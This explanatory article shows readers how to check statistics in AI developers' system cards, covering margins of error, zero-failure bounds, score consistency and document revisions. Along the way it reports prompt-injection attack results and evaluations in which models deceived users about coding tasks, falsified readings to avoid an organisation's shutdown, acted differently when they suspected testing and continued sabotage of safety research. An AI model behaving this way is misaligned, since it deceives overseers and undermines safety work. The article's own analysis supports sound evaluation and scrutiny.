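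The caption doesn't define the ± sign, but readers can work out its meaning from the numbers. Opus 4.6's rate of harmless responses without extended thinking is 99.11%, with a margin of ±0.06. One standard error would be 0.035 points, a 90% margin 0.058 and a 95% margin 0.070. Only the 90% margin rounds to 0.06. Across the table, 11 of the 12 margins fit a 90% interval, and only one fits a 95% interval. The exception is Sonnet 4.5's overall margin, which is 0.0552 by the formula but 0.05 in the card. A program that used 1.64 instead of 1.645 would have rounded down, so this mismatch isn't a concern.

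A reader who assumed the more usual 95% would therefore think the results slightly more certain than they are.

The close match also suggests that Anthropic treated all 70,000 prompts as independent, which they may not be. The company created several versions of each prompt by changing its style, and a model that fails on one version is probably more likely to fail on another. To take invented figures, if the prompts came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the margin of ±0.06 should be about ±0.10.

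The companion table covers harmless prompts with elaborate justifications, and 8 of its 12 margins fit the 90% formula. The other four, all for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, are 0.01 points wider than the formula predicts. Lost answers could explain the difference, because all 12 margins would fit the formula with about 66,000 usable answers per setting. A method that allowed for slight clustering would widen the margins similarly.

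The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is harder to check because Anthropic gives margins of error for its main test of harmful requests but not the number of prompts. A reader can still estimate that number. The estimates below assume that the margins are again 90% intervals and that the models answered through the API without a system prompt.

| Model | Harmless response rate | Printed margin | Implied number of answers |
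|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | ±0.16 | 37,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | ±0.15 | 39,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | ±0.21 | 18,000 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | ±0.20 | 19,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | ±0.73 | 2,600 |

The first four rows are consistent with one another. Anthropic says it combined results with thinking on and off for models that let users choose, and reported only results with thinking on for the others. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 offer the choice, so they should have about twice as many answers as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and they do. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the test, but the margins of error suggest roughly 19,000 answers per setting.

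Fable 5.1's reported margin in the test through the programming interface is ±0.73, but with 19,000 answers it should be about ±0.27. Its result on claude.ai, 99.53% with a margin of ±0.08, implies about 20,000 answers, so the problem affects only the programming interface test. The section that reports the result doesn't explain the difference.

The implied number of answers is about a seventh of the number for Fable 5, whichever confidence level the company used, and the test covers seven languages. Perhaps the margin or the score was calculated from prompts in only one language. The margin could also be a typing error, or it could come from a method that treats all seven translations of a prompt as a single item, although the translations would have to produce almost identical results to widen the margin this much. The match with the number of languages is suggestive, but it could be a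 coincidence, because it is often possible to find a ratio that seems meaningful.

Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 5 under any of these explanations, since the gap of 1.67 points is more than twice the wider margin. But the size of the gap still depends on the explanation. Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.6 card that the model's harmless response rate ranges from 99.11% in English to 99.87% in Arabic, so a score from one language isn't strictly comparable with an average over seven.

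### When the model never failed

The same card reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests through the API, and it gives no margin of error. The simple formula can't provide a useful one, because when p is 0 the standard error is also 0, which would wrongly imply certainty that the model never refuses such requests.

A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If the model fails with probability q on each independent attempt, the chance of no failures in N attempts is (1 − q) to the power N. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives approximately

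q = 3 / N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If a test finds no failures in 200 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

Anthropic tested attacks on Fable 5.1 in a web browser by hiding malicious instructions in 110 test environments and giving the attacker ten attempts in each. It reports that no attack succeeded with its strongest safeguards switched on. If the 1,100 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.27%, at 95% confidence.

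They weren't independent, as figures in the card show. Without the safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, all in the same 10 environments. If every attempt had an equal and independent chance of success, the 29 successes would have been spread over about 26 environments. An attack that works once in an environment evidently tends to work there again, so the environment is a safer unit to count. With the safeguards, no attack succeeded in any of the 110 environments, which puts the upper bound at 3/110, or 2.7%. An attacker with ten tries might therefore still succeed in about one environment in 37.

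One of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5 succeeded under the same safeguards. The upper bound on the success rate is about 4.7/N after one success in N attempts, compared with 3/N after none. The difference between the card's 0% and 0.09% is therefore no evidence that the newer model is safer in this setting.

Elsewhere the denominator is smaller than it seems. In a test of attacks on coding agents, Anthropic reports that none succeeded against the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which puts an upper bound of 0.8% on the success rate. A classifier had sent about 95% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because they looked like hacking. With a stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, again with no successful attacks, which lowers the bound to 0.1%. But these requests aren't a random sample of attacks, because the classifier had already removed the ones it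 rated most suspicious. Users get the whole system, which failed in 56.87% of the stronger attacker's attempts when it ran without extra safeguards.

The rule also holds only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Anthropic generated the browser attacks by testing them against Opus 4.7 and then reused them, so nobody tailored them to Fable 5.1. A human attacker who learns from each refusal doesn't draw attacks at random from a fixed set. 10a Labs, an outside testing company, sent more than 6,700 prompts to Fable 5.1 and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Dividing 3 by 6,700 gives 0.045%, but it's hard to say what that would be a percentage of.

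Six days after publishing its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The 3/N rule is useful because it limits what a test with no observed failures can show even under ideal conditions, and actual conditions are usually worse.

### Searching for a possible table of decisions

Some systems in a card sort things into two classes. A safety filter, for example, decides whether to block a prompt. Its results fit into a table with four counts: harmful prompts blocked, harmful prompts allowed, benign prompts blocked and benign prompts allowed. Machine-learning researchers call this table a confusion matrix and use it to calculate most of the usual scores for classifiers.

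Suppose a developer tests a filter on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The developer reports in its card that the filter detects 95% of the harmful prompts, raises false alarms on 3% of the benign ones and has an accuracy of 97%. The first two numbers mean that the filter blocked 95 harmful prompts and allowed 97 benign ones. It was right 192 times out of 200, so its accuracy must be 96%, not the reported 97%.

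GRIM would not have detected this contradiction, because 97% of 200 is a whole number. A reader can find it only by considering the three scores together.

Attila Fazekas and György Kovács developed a general version of the check in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. The reader enters the number of items in each class, the reported scores and how much they were rounded. A program then tries every possible combination of how many items in each class were classified correctly. For the filter, the number of harmful prompts blocked and the number of benign prompts allowed each have 101 possible values, which makes 10,201 combinations. The scores pass if at least one combination gives all of them after rounding. Otherwise, either a score is wrong or the test wasn't what the reader assumed. For larger tests, the program goes through the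 possible counts for one class and calculates which counts for the other would fit, so it can handle millions of items.

A search can also recover scores the developer left out. If the card gave only an accuracy of 96.0% and a precision (the share of blocked prompts that were harmful) of 96.9%, the only combination that would fit is 95 harmful prompts blocked and 97 benign prompts allowed, and the reader could then calculate the detection rate.

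*mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) describes a free program that runs these tests. It supports 20 common scores when they come from a single table. When a researcher averages scores calculated separately for several groups, there are too many combinations to search one by one, so the program uses a technique called integer programming and supports only four scores.

The method's best-known success came from images of the retina. Researchers train programs to trace blood vessels in these images and rank the programs by accuracy, often on the same 20 test photographs. Each photograph shows the retina as a disc surrounded by black corners, which make up about 30% of the pixels. Any program can correctly label the corners as containing no blood vessels, so one that correctly labels about 94% of the pixels inside the disc scores about 95.8% on the whole photograph. Some researchers counted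 the corners and others didn't, and they usually didn't say which.

Kovács and Fazekas tested the scores in more than 100 papers under both assumptions. About 30% of the scores fitted neither. Each of the others fitted only one, which revealed the assumption the researchers had used. The rankings mixed the two kinds of score, so a program could appear to beat its rivals because its developers had counted the black corners.

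A developer can raise a safety filter's accuracy score in the same way, by adding easy benign prompts to the test. If the filter in the example faced 900 more benign prompts and allowed all of them, its accuracy would rise from 96% to 99.3%, but it would still miss the same number of harmful prompts.

Contradictions can also point to a specific mistake. Several papers reported almost perfect predictions of premature birth from a set of 300 recordings, only 38 of them from premature births. One paper reported 94.47% accuracy, with 91.39% of premature births and 97.33% of normal births correctly identified, averaged over five parts of the data. There are 918 ways to divide the 38 premature and 262 normal recordings into five parts that meet the basic requirements, and none can produce those scores. The scores become possible if the data contained 244 premature births. The researchers had used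 software to create artificial cases, and had apparently let near-copies of the training data into the test data. Another team had reached the same conclusion by rebuilding the methods of 11 papers.

Fazekas and Kovács stress that their test produces no false alarms because it involves no probabilities, but a reader who applies it with a wrong assumption about the experiment can still get one. Of the seven highly cited skin cancer papers that Fazekas and Kovács were able to test, two had scores that were inconsistent throughout with the experiment each paper appeared to describe. In one of the two, the authors had weighted the scores in an uncommon way, and allowing for this removed the inconsistency.

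The simplest check needs no software. Accuracy is a weighted average of the rates for the two classes, so it must lie between them. A filter that is right about 95% of harmful prompts and 97% of benign prompts can't have an accuracy of 98%, whatever the mix of prompts. If the card doesn't give the mix, readers can't rule out the reported accuracy of 97% either, because rounding would produce it if at least three-quarters of the prompts were benign.

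System cards offer fewer opportunities to check numbers against one another than medical papers do. Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.1 refused the 61 malicious prompts in Claude Code and how often it helped with 61 harmless or ambiguous ones. These rates have separate denominators, and no third score combines them, so neither rate limits what the other can be. The check becomes useful when a developer also reports overall accuracy, precision or an F1 score for the same prompts.

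### Recomputing p-values and rebuilding datasets

Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number related to the sample size) and a p-value. A reader who knows which test was used can calculate any one of these from the other two. For example, a t statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a two-sided p-value of 0.036, so a reported p-value of 0.01 would be inconsistent with them. The program statcheck extracts such results from papers and recomputes the p-values.

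In a large survey of psychology papers, Michèle Nuijten and colleagues (2016) found inconsistencies in about half. Roughly one paper in eight had a serious inconsistency, where the recomputed p-value fell on the other side of the usual significance threshold, which may have affected a conclusion.

The psychologist Thomas Schmidt objected that statcheck can't handle corrected p-values. Researchers who run many tests should often adjust their p-values upwards. The program may flag these adjusted values as errors but pass a paper that wrongly omits the adjustment. Nuijten and colleagues responded in 2017 with a validation study that put the program's accuracy between 96.2% and 99.9%, depending on the settings. The program is usually right about the results it can read, but it may wrongly flag the more careful authors.

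Statcheck is almost useless for system cards, which seldom print test statistics in the format it needs. But its method of recalculating significance from reported numbers can still be used to check claims made in words. For example, Anthropic writes that Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.6 on the 70,000 disguised prompts by a statistically significant amount. Their overall rates are 99.28% and 99.18%, with standard errors of 0.023 and 0.024 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 0.033 points. The gap of 0.10 points is about three times as large, which gives a p-value of about 0.002, so the claim holds under the company's assumptions. The difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level if clustering reduced the 140,000 answers per model to the equivalent of fewer than about 59,000 independent ones.

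In the later card, by contrast, Anthropic describes a difference between two models as indistinguishable from noise. In a computer-use test, two of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 against Opus 5. If the models were equally robust, seven successes would split at least this unevenly about 45% of the time, so Anthropic is right. Its statement favours the older model, Opus 5, which had the worse result.

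SPRITE reconstructs datasets that could have produced a reported average and standard deviation. It starts with a made-up set of whole numbers that has the reported average. It then repeatedly raises one value and lowers another by the same amount, which keeps the average the same, until the standard deviation matches too. Running it many times produces a collection of possible datasets. If they all contain something absurd, such as a child who ate an impossible amount of food, the reported numbers are probably wrong.

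SPRITE adds nothing for pass-or-fail results, because a refusal rate and a denominator already determine how many ones and zeros there are. It could be more informative about scores from an AI judge. Suppose a judge rates 20 transcripts for deception in whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the card reports an average of 1.90 and a standard deviation of 2.8. Although the average is low, the only scores that fit both figures are eighteen 1s and two 10s, so the judge must have given two transcripts the highest possible deception rating.

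Without the standard deviation, many other sets of scores would fit, including eighteen 2s and two 1s. So if a developer reports only the average, readers can't tell whether the model was often slightly deceptive or occasionally extremely deceptive.

Outsiders can infer less from a median. Anthropic ran its test of political influence campaigns eight times per scenario and reports that a Mythos 5.1 variant with reduced safety training had a median score of 29.5 out of 32 in a voter suppression scenario. The median of eight scores is halfway between the fourth and fifth when they are ranked. If the scores are whole numbers, four attempts must have scored 30 or more and the other four 29 or less. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the lower four was a complete failure.

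### Adding up the parts

The last check needs only arithmetic. When a card divides a result into groups, the overall rate must equal the average of the group rates, weighted by group size. If the sizes are unknown, the overall rate must still lie between the lowest and highest group rates.

The Opus 4.6 card breaks its standard safety results down by language. Opus 4.6's harmless response rates in the seven languages average 99.636%, which matches the overall rate of 99.64%. The averages also match the overall rates for the three other models, and for all four models on harmless requests. Because the unweighted averages fit so well, the languages probably had about the same number of prompts.

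A correct overall rate can look wrong when the groups differ in size. In the invented card, each group contained 50 prompts, so refusal rates of 93%, 94%, 94% and 95% couldn't produce an overall rate of 94.5%. They could have if the 95% group had contained five-eighths of the prompts and the other three groups one-eighth each.

Counts allow better checks than rates do. In one test of hidden malicious instructions, Anthropic reports one successful attack in the 1,653 attempts that an older model handled, and four in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. The total is five in 7,124, or 0.07%, which agrees with the printed overall rate of 0.1%. The older model handled 23.2% of the attempts, and the card gives 23%. Anthropic concludes that handing requests to the older model doesn't reduce robustness, but one success in 1,653 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, four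 times the rate observed for Fable 5.1.

Reported differences between scores are also worth checking, because people often type them by hand and forget to update them. On DeepSearchQA, the search test with 900 prompts, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored 92.5% with several agents, "a 1.4 pp improvement" over the best single-agent score of 91.3%. Those scores differ by 1.2 points. Rounding could explain a reported difference of almost 1.3, but not 1.4. One of the three numbers must be wrong, and if it is the difference, the card slightly exaggerates the benefit of using several agents.

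## What comparing documents and versions reveals

At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI showed a chart of "coding deception", or how often a model misleads the user about a coding task it can't complete. The chart gave 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. Those numbers would make GPT-5 slightly more deceptive than o3, but o3's bar was roughly three times as high as GPT-5's, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*.

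Readers could catch this error from the height of GPT-5's bar, which is a second record of the same measurement. If 50.0% had been right, the bar should have been about 5% taller than o3's, but it was only a third as high, which implies a rate of about 16%. Another pair of bars on the same slide, for questions about a missing image, matched their labels of 9% and 86.7%, so the slide probably didn't use an unusual scale. GRIM couldn't have caught the error, because 50.0% is a possible result for any even number of attempts.

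OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated the day of the launch, also supports this reading, giving rates of 0.17 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for o3. OpenAI later posted a corrected chart with 16.5%, which is consistent with both the bar and the card.

The error made GPT-5 look three times as deceptive as OpenAI had found it to be, so deliberate inflation is a poor explanation. Another chart in the same video had an error in the company's favour. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, o3 scored 69.1% and GPT-4o scored 30.8%, but their bars were the same height. The labels were right and o3's bar was too short, which made GPT-5, at 74.9%, look far ahead of o3. When a bar doesn't match its label, it usually takes a third source to tell which is wrong.

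### Matching like with like

Two scores are comparable only if they share the same model, snapshot, test version, grader and test setup. After checking that these match, a reader can trace one figure, such as o3's rate of coding deception, from the launch post to the system card and the cards for later models. If the figure changes even though all five match, the cause is either chance or a mistake.

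Scores reported under the same model name may come from different snapshots. In August 2026 OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while the July version stayed in use under the same name in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two by month. On a test of biology requests with both peaceful and harmful uses, the July version gave safe answers 91.1% of the time and the August version 94.5%. Someone who matched the scores by name alone would wrongly conclude that they contradict each other. For the hacking tests in the same document, OpenAI used near-final snapshots instead of the models it released.

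*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through a programming interface. All nine use dated or numbered identifiers, but none publishes enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in the safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, has replaced the model behind the name deepseek-chat several times since May 2024.

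Scores on the same test can also cover different tasks. When OpenAI corrected its SWE-bench chart, it added a note that it had used 477 of the 500 tasks. PC Gamer reports that observers, including Elon Musk, wondered about the other 23 because GPT-5's 74.9% only just beat the 74.5% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5's score on all 500 would be 71.5% if it had failed every missing task and 76.1% if it had solved them all. To match 74.5%, it would have had to solve about two-thirds of them, which is plausible if they were of ordinary difficulty but doubtful if they were unusually hard.

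Developers sometimes change a test's whole format. OpenAI tested earlier models on virology questions with a single correct option. For GPT-5, on SecureBio's advice, it switched to a harder version in which several options can be correct. A lower score from one system card to the next could therefore come from the new format, even if the model had improved.

The grader's definition can matter even more. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested GPT-5 before its release for covert actions, such as falsifying measurements or breaking a promise not to use a forbidden tool. After OpenAI published the system card, Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception in one test environment, the "Impossible Coding Task", and the rate there fell from 57% to 2.1%.

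Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports revised averages over 24 environments of 2.46% for GPT-5 and 5.12% for o3. If the environments count equally, this one change lowered GPT-5's average by about 2.3 points, from what would otherwise have been about 4.75%. Apollo describes the new averages as "slightly lower" than the ones in the card, but by this estimate GPT-5's nearly halved. The revised figures for the two models are still comparable with each other, but a reader could mistakenly compare GPT-5's average from the system card with a newer model's average under the stricter definition.

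In the system card, Apollo reported that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions when it showed signs of knowing it was being tested, which suggested that this knowledge made it behave better. With the new definition and better graders, Apollo found no significant link within most individual environments, and it no longer regards the pattern as clear evidence of that effect.

Adding a few words to the instructions can have a similar effect. In another of Apollo's tests, GPT-5 can falsify readings to stop regulators from shutting an organisation down. It did so in 3.4% of attempts when the instructions only gave it a goal, and in 21% when they added that nothing else mattered.

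With so many differences, one model can have several correct "deception rates".

| What the testers measured | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Conversations typical of real use | about 4.8% | about 2.1% |
| Apollo's 24 environments, after the revision | 5.12% | 2.46% |

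The fourth row comes from a near-final version of GPT-5 and an automated monitor that made some mistakes. Its 2.1% is unrelated to the identical revised rate in Apollo's impossible coding task. GPT-5 does better than o3 in all five rows, which is better evidence of an improvement than any single row.

### Old models with new scores

Developers usually print older models' scores beside the new one's, and a reader can check those scores against the earlier cards. A difference isn't necessarily an error. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI warned that its figures for models still in service came from the latest versions of those models and might "vary slightly" from the values at launch. By August 2026 OpenAI had gone further, writing that readers generally shouldn't compare scores from earlier cards directly with the latest ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. Anthropic puts a similar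 note under many of the tables in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, attributing the differences to "routine evaluation updates".

These warnings are reasonable, since continuing to use an outdated test would be worse. But they also make errors harder to find, because they can explain almost any difference. The safest comparison is between models in the same table, provided the developer reran the current test on the older ones.

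Some of the variation is chance, and the Fable 5 card gives a rough idea of how much. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards on subjects such as hacking and biology. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time and Mythos 5 54%. The safeguards shouldn't affect such conversations, so the four-point difference is probably noise, and a change of that size between two cards on this test would mean very little.

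A developer can describe the same number differently in different documents. OpenAI compares its models with 19 scientists on 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures. In the GPT-5 card, it calls 54% the "consensus expert baseline" and reports that the median expert scored 42%. In the August 2026 document, it calls 54% "80th-percentile expert performance" and uses it as the threshold for concern. A consensus score pools the experts' answers, while a percentile ranks the experts individually, so the two would be equal only by coincidence. OpenAI also describes the experts' 22.1% on the virology test as a median in the GPT-5 card and a mean in the August 2026 document.

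These could be wording mistakes, but the first one affects a safety threshold. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.14% on the laboratory questions, which is below 54% but above the median expert's 42%. If 54% is the consensus score, the 80th-percentile expert's score could be higher or lower.

### Checking sentences against tables

Many readers see only the summary of a system card, so a mistake there can do more damage than one in a table. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI writes that gpt-5-main was nearly three times better than GPT-4o on a test of sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), with scores of 0.145 and 0.052 "respectively". Lower is better on this test, so that order gives the new model the worse score. The table has the scores the other way round, which fits the claim of "nearly three times" better, so the sentence probably lists them in the wrong order.

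Anthropic made a more important mistake of this kind in the first versions of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The executive summary described alignment risk, the risk that the model itself will act harmfully against people's intentions, as "low", but the detailed section rated it "very low". On June 25, 2026, more than two weeks after publication, Anthropic changed the summary to "very low". A comparison of the June 11 and June 25 versions shows no other changes to the executive summary.

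This error also made the model look worse, but it could have hidden a later change. In the September card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic rated the risk as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A reader who remembered the original June summary would have seen "low" both times and concluded that nothing had changed. The corrected summary gives the June rating as "very low", which makes the increase clear.

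### The CAISS comparison

*The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis*, a July 2026 report from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. In its summary, Simula accuses Anthropic of reporting safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and the researchers call this the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence showed. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly.

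The most striking claim is that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The card contains the figures behind it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that Mythos 5 continued to compromise the research in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's rate was therefore seven times that of Mythos Preview and fourteen times that of the two Opus models. Since AISI rounded the rates, the true ratio to Mythos Preview could be between about five and ten.

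But Simula leaves out an important condition. AISI's 14% comes from a test in which it gave the model a record of work that already contained sabotage, supposedly by the model, and let it continue. When the model started from the beginning, AISI found no sabotage. A fair summary would be "seven times more likely to continue sabotage already under way". UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes its aim as simulating how models might behave while assisting with research inside AI companies. AISI was unsure what the 14% meant for real use, but called the increase noteworthy because a model might slip into bad behaviour and then persist in it.

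Simula also says that the model's handling of self-harm had declined. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time in long conversations through the API, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview. The margins of error are 14 and 13 points, which gives a margin of about 19 points on the difference (the square root of 14² + 13²), so the 16-point drop could be due to chance. However, Anthropic's own policy experts read the conversations and also found the newer model slightly weaker, mainly because it more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker. The scores and the experts' findings together make a real decline fairly likely.

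The evidence on prompt injection is more mixed. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety. But Mythos 5 also achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection attacks.

Anthropic disclosed some bad results more prominently than others. The executive summary mentions "some regressions" on suicide and self-harm, and says that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely addressed the problems there. Fable 5 does score 96% on claude.ai, but developers who use the model without that prompt get the version that scored 58%.

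CAISS has a stronger case on the sabotage result. In the executive summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" in tests of its behaviour and omits AISI's finding of 14% against 1%, which appears about 130 pages in. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that misaligned behaviour was low and similar to Opus 4.8's. That sentence refers to the company's own automated assessment, so it can be accurate even though it leaves out the least favourable outside result.

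Comparing cards can also reveal that a developer has stopped disclosing something, which nobody could notice from the new card alone. Simula found that Anthropic had dropped certain details about test material in its training data. Simula still considers Anthropic more open on this subject than OpenAI and Google. It also found comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

### Changelogs and archived copies

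Another of Simula's charges shows why it matters which version a critic read. Simula objects to a safeguard that makes the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without users being told. On June 9, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards against developing rival AI models "will not be visible to the user". Two days later, it changed the safeguard and revised the text to say that such requests are passed to an older Opus model and that users of its own apps are notified. The charge is true of the first version but was out of date by July.

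Anthropic recorded in the card's changelog that the safeguard now falls back to an Opus model, but not that the earlier safeguard had been invisible. Readers can still find the original sentence on Hacker News, a technology forum, where somebody copied it into a discussion on the day of publication. A saved copy of the card would be more reliable.

Changelogs are still useful because they give outsiders a list of known errors, and some entries change what a score means without changing the score. On June 25, Anthropic corrected its description of a test called BenchCAD, which had included a grading change that Anthropic hadn't yet made in the runs behind the published results. Anyone relying on the original description would have matched those scores with the wrong grader. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected an outside group's findings to match the latest version of that group's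 report, so it helps to archive outside testers' reports too.

OpenAI marks some additions in the text. The GPT-5 card still carries its original date of August 7, 2025, but one section is labelled as added on April 24, 2026. A reader would need an old copy to find out whether any other sentence has changed since the launch.

Archiving a document takes little effort. The archivist should save the file, its web address, the download time and a hash, which is a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so two people can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same version. For older versions, Abraham and Bucknall used the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages, to reconstruct companies' documentation as it stood up to a year earlier.

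A monitoring service called ConductAtlas compares versions of documents automatically. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) records different hashes for the copies of July 8 and July 14, along with one added sentence, one removed sentence and 251 modified ones. Nearly all the differences were in spacing, punctuation and page numbers, so the number of edits is a poor measure of their importance. The main change was a new changelog entry about BrowseComp, dated July 10, with instructions for reproducing the test. The effective date ConductAtlas gives can also mislead, because July 14 is when it detected the change, four days after the date in the changelog.

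An edit that is missing from the changelog deserves an explanation if it changes a score, a denominator, a description of the method or a conclusion about risk. A missing entry isn't necessarily suspicious, since few people would list a punctuation fix. A fair report of an unlisted edit would give both wordings, the dates of both copies and the relevant part of the changelog.

### How much developers leave out

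A September 2026 study measured how fully developers report revisions to their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to certain tests and to certain actions if a model proves dangerous. The study excludes system cards, so its percentages do not measure how often developers hide changes to test scores.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available public version of 12 developers' frameworks, along with the changelogs and announcements for each revision. Zhu then compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, recording which commitments the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, moved, removed or added. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, a threshold, the scope of a commitment or the strength of the obligation. For each material change, Zhu considered whether someone who read only the developer's own account would learn about it.

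For eight of the pairs, the developer gave an account of what had changed. Those pairs contained 392 material changes. Developers didn't mention 118 of them (30%), and for another 134 they named the general area but not what had changed or in which direction. If those also count as undisclosed, the share rises to 64%. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as accelerating AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It changed the comparison to "historical rates", removed the number, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

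Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the stricter count, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. The silent share was higher for the first group in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu doesn't infer intent from this, and suggests that changelog writers may simply be keen on the new measures they helped create.

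The figures depend on many judgements about wording. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks, although some of the documents were Anthropic's own. No second person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they mostly agreed with Zhu about which changes were material. They often disagreed about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly, but much less often about whether the developer had mentioned it at all. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments lowers the rates to 20% and 49%.

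The same method could work for system cards. A researcher would save each version, list every score and description that changed, and check how many of the changes appear in the changelog. Zhu's results suggest that it is also worth recording whether each change is favourable, because leaving out an unfavourable change is more telling when the changelog lists favourable ones.

Readers have to guess much less about what changed when a developer publishes a redline, which is a copy with every edit marked. Anthropic published one for a recent revision of its framework, and it showed all five material changes. The accompanying changelog and version history omitted two of them. Readers can make their own redline with any program that compares files, but only if they have both versions. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions of another document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, from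 the site that hosts it. That document's changelog describes the changes between versions, but readers without the old copies can't check its accuracy.

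## Are the results too good, too regular or selected?

Reported numbers can be arithmetically possible, agree with one another and stay the same in every version of a document, and still be very unlikely. Suppose someone reports tossing a fair coin 100 times a day for ten days and getting exactly 50 heads every day. Fifty is the most likely number of heads on any one day, but it comes up only about 8% of the time, and the chance of ten such days in a row is about one in a hundred billion.

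Tests for whether results are too good, too regular or selected give a probability. To calculate it, the reader has to assume how chance affected the results, and a wrong assumption can make sound results look invented.

### Clinical trials whose groups are too alike

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to groups by chance. They usually publish a baseline table showing each group's average age, weight, blood pressure and so on before treatment. The differences between the groups should be about as large as chance would produce. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, turned this into a test for invented trials, because somebody who invents a trial wants the groups to look similar and may make them more similar than random allocation would.

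The first step is to calculate a p-value for each row of the table from the averages, standard deviations and group sizes. *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs* (Brown, 2017) gives the example of two groups of 100 people with average ages of 43.31 and 42.74 and standard deviations of about 8.6. The p-value is 0.64, meaning that random allocation would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. Over many rows, the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth above 0.9.

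The second step combines the rows. The reader converts each p-value into a z-score, its position on a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.95 becomes 1.64. For k rows, the combined score is

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k

If the rows are independent, Z follows the same bell curve, so the reader can convert it back into a single p-value for the trial. Brown takes five rows with p-values of 0.95, 0.84, 0.43, 0.75 and 0.92. Their z-scores add up to 4.54, which divided by √5 gives a Z of 2.03, and the chance of a Z that high is 2%. Adding five more rows with p-values around 0.8 lowers that chance to 0.2%, although none of the ten rows would look odd on its own. The groups are too alike if the trial's p-value is close to 0 and too different if it is close to 1.

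The test's most famous success was the case of Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist. According to Nautilus' *How the Biggest Fabricator in Science Got Caught*, three colleagues had warned in 2000 that his data on an anti-nausea drug were "incredibly nice". The journal that printed their letter later published 11 more of his papers. In 2012 Carlisle analysed 168 of Fujii's trials and found patterns that chance would produce about once in 10³³ attempts. A Japanese inquiry then concluded that only three of 212 papers contained clearly reliable data. Nautilus puts the number of fabricated papers at 171, while *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers* (Dyer, 2012) puts it at 172.

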